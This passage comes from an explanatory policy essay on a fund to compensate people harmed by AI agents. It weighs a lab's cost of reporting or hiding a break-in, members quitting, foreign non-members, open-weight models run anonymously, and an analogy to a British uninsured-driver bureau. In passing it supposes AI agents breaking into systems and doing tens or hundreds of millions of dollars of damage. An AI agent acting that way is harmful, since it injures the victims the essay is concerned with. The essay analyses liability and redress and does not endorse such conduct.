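On day 0, though, the lab has to decide whether to report the break-in. If it does, it pays $7 million. If it hides the break-in and someone traces it, the lab loses its deposit and membership, together worth $65 million, and still owes the $7 million. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, hiding the break-in costs an average of $7.2 million, so the lab saves only $200,000 on average by reporting.

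Hiding a break-in that did $20 million of harm would cost a lab only $8.5 million on average, so the lab would do better to stay silent. If outsiders could trace half of all hidden break-ins, that average would rise to $42.5 million. Better tracing therefore matters most for the worst incidents, which labs have the strongest reason to hide.

### Those who leave, and those who never join

If the agent did $300 million of damage, the lab would rather give up $65 million and leave. The scheme could require each member to sign a promise, enforceable in court, that covers everything its agents did before the member left. But a promise is worth little if the lab is bankrupt. American investors have won many FINRA awards that they could not collect, often because the broker had gone out of business.

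A foreign lab that never joined would have no deposit to lose. If the fund paid its victims anyway, members would be paying for a competitor's carelessness and might leave too. Some American developers might also remain outside the labs' planned authority at first. Its first round of evaluations is unlikely to include Meta or many developers of open models, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Governments could make membership a condition of selling to their citizens, but the scheme would then no longer be private, and it would not reach a lab that sold nothing in those countries.

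International reporting might at least spread warnings. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that on 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme to share lessons from serious incidents across countries and companies. A victim of a foreign lab's agent might then learn how it got in, but would still need a way to make the lab pay.

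Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent runs on an open-weight model. Anyone can download one and run it on rented computers under a false name, so even a perfect record of what the agent did may not identify its operator. The developer is easy to identify but may have had no control over how a stranger used the model.

Since 1946, British motor insurers have jointly funded a bureau that pays people injured by uninsured drivers. It later began to pay victims of untraced drivers too. Insurers pass the cost on to everyone who buys a policy. A levy on AI and cloud companies could similarly fund compensation for victims of unidentified agents, though it would not deter the people who ran them.

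The bureau can rely on its income because the law requires every motor insurer to belong to it. A fund for people harmed by AI would probably need compulsory membership too. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons listed mandatory incident reporting, along with liability and redress, among ten gaps in the rules on AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).
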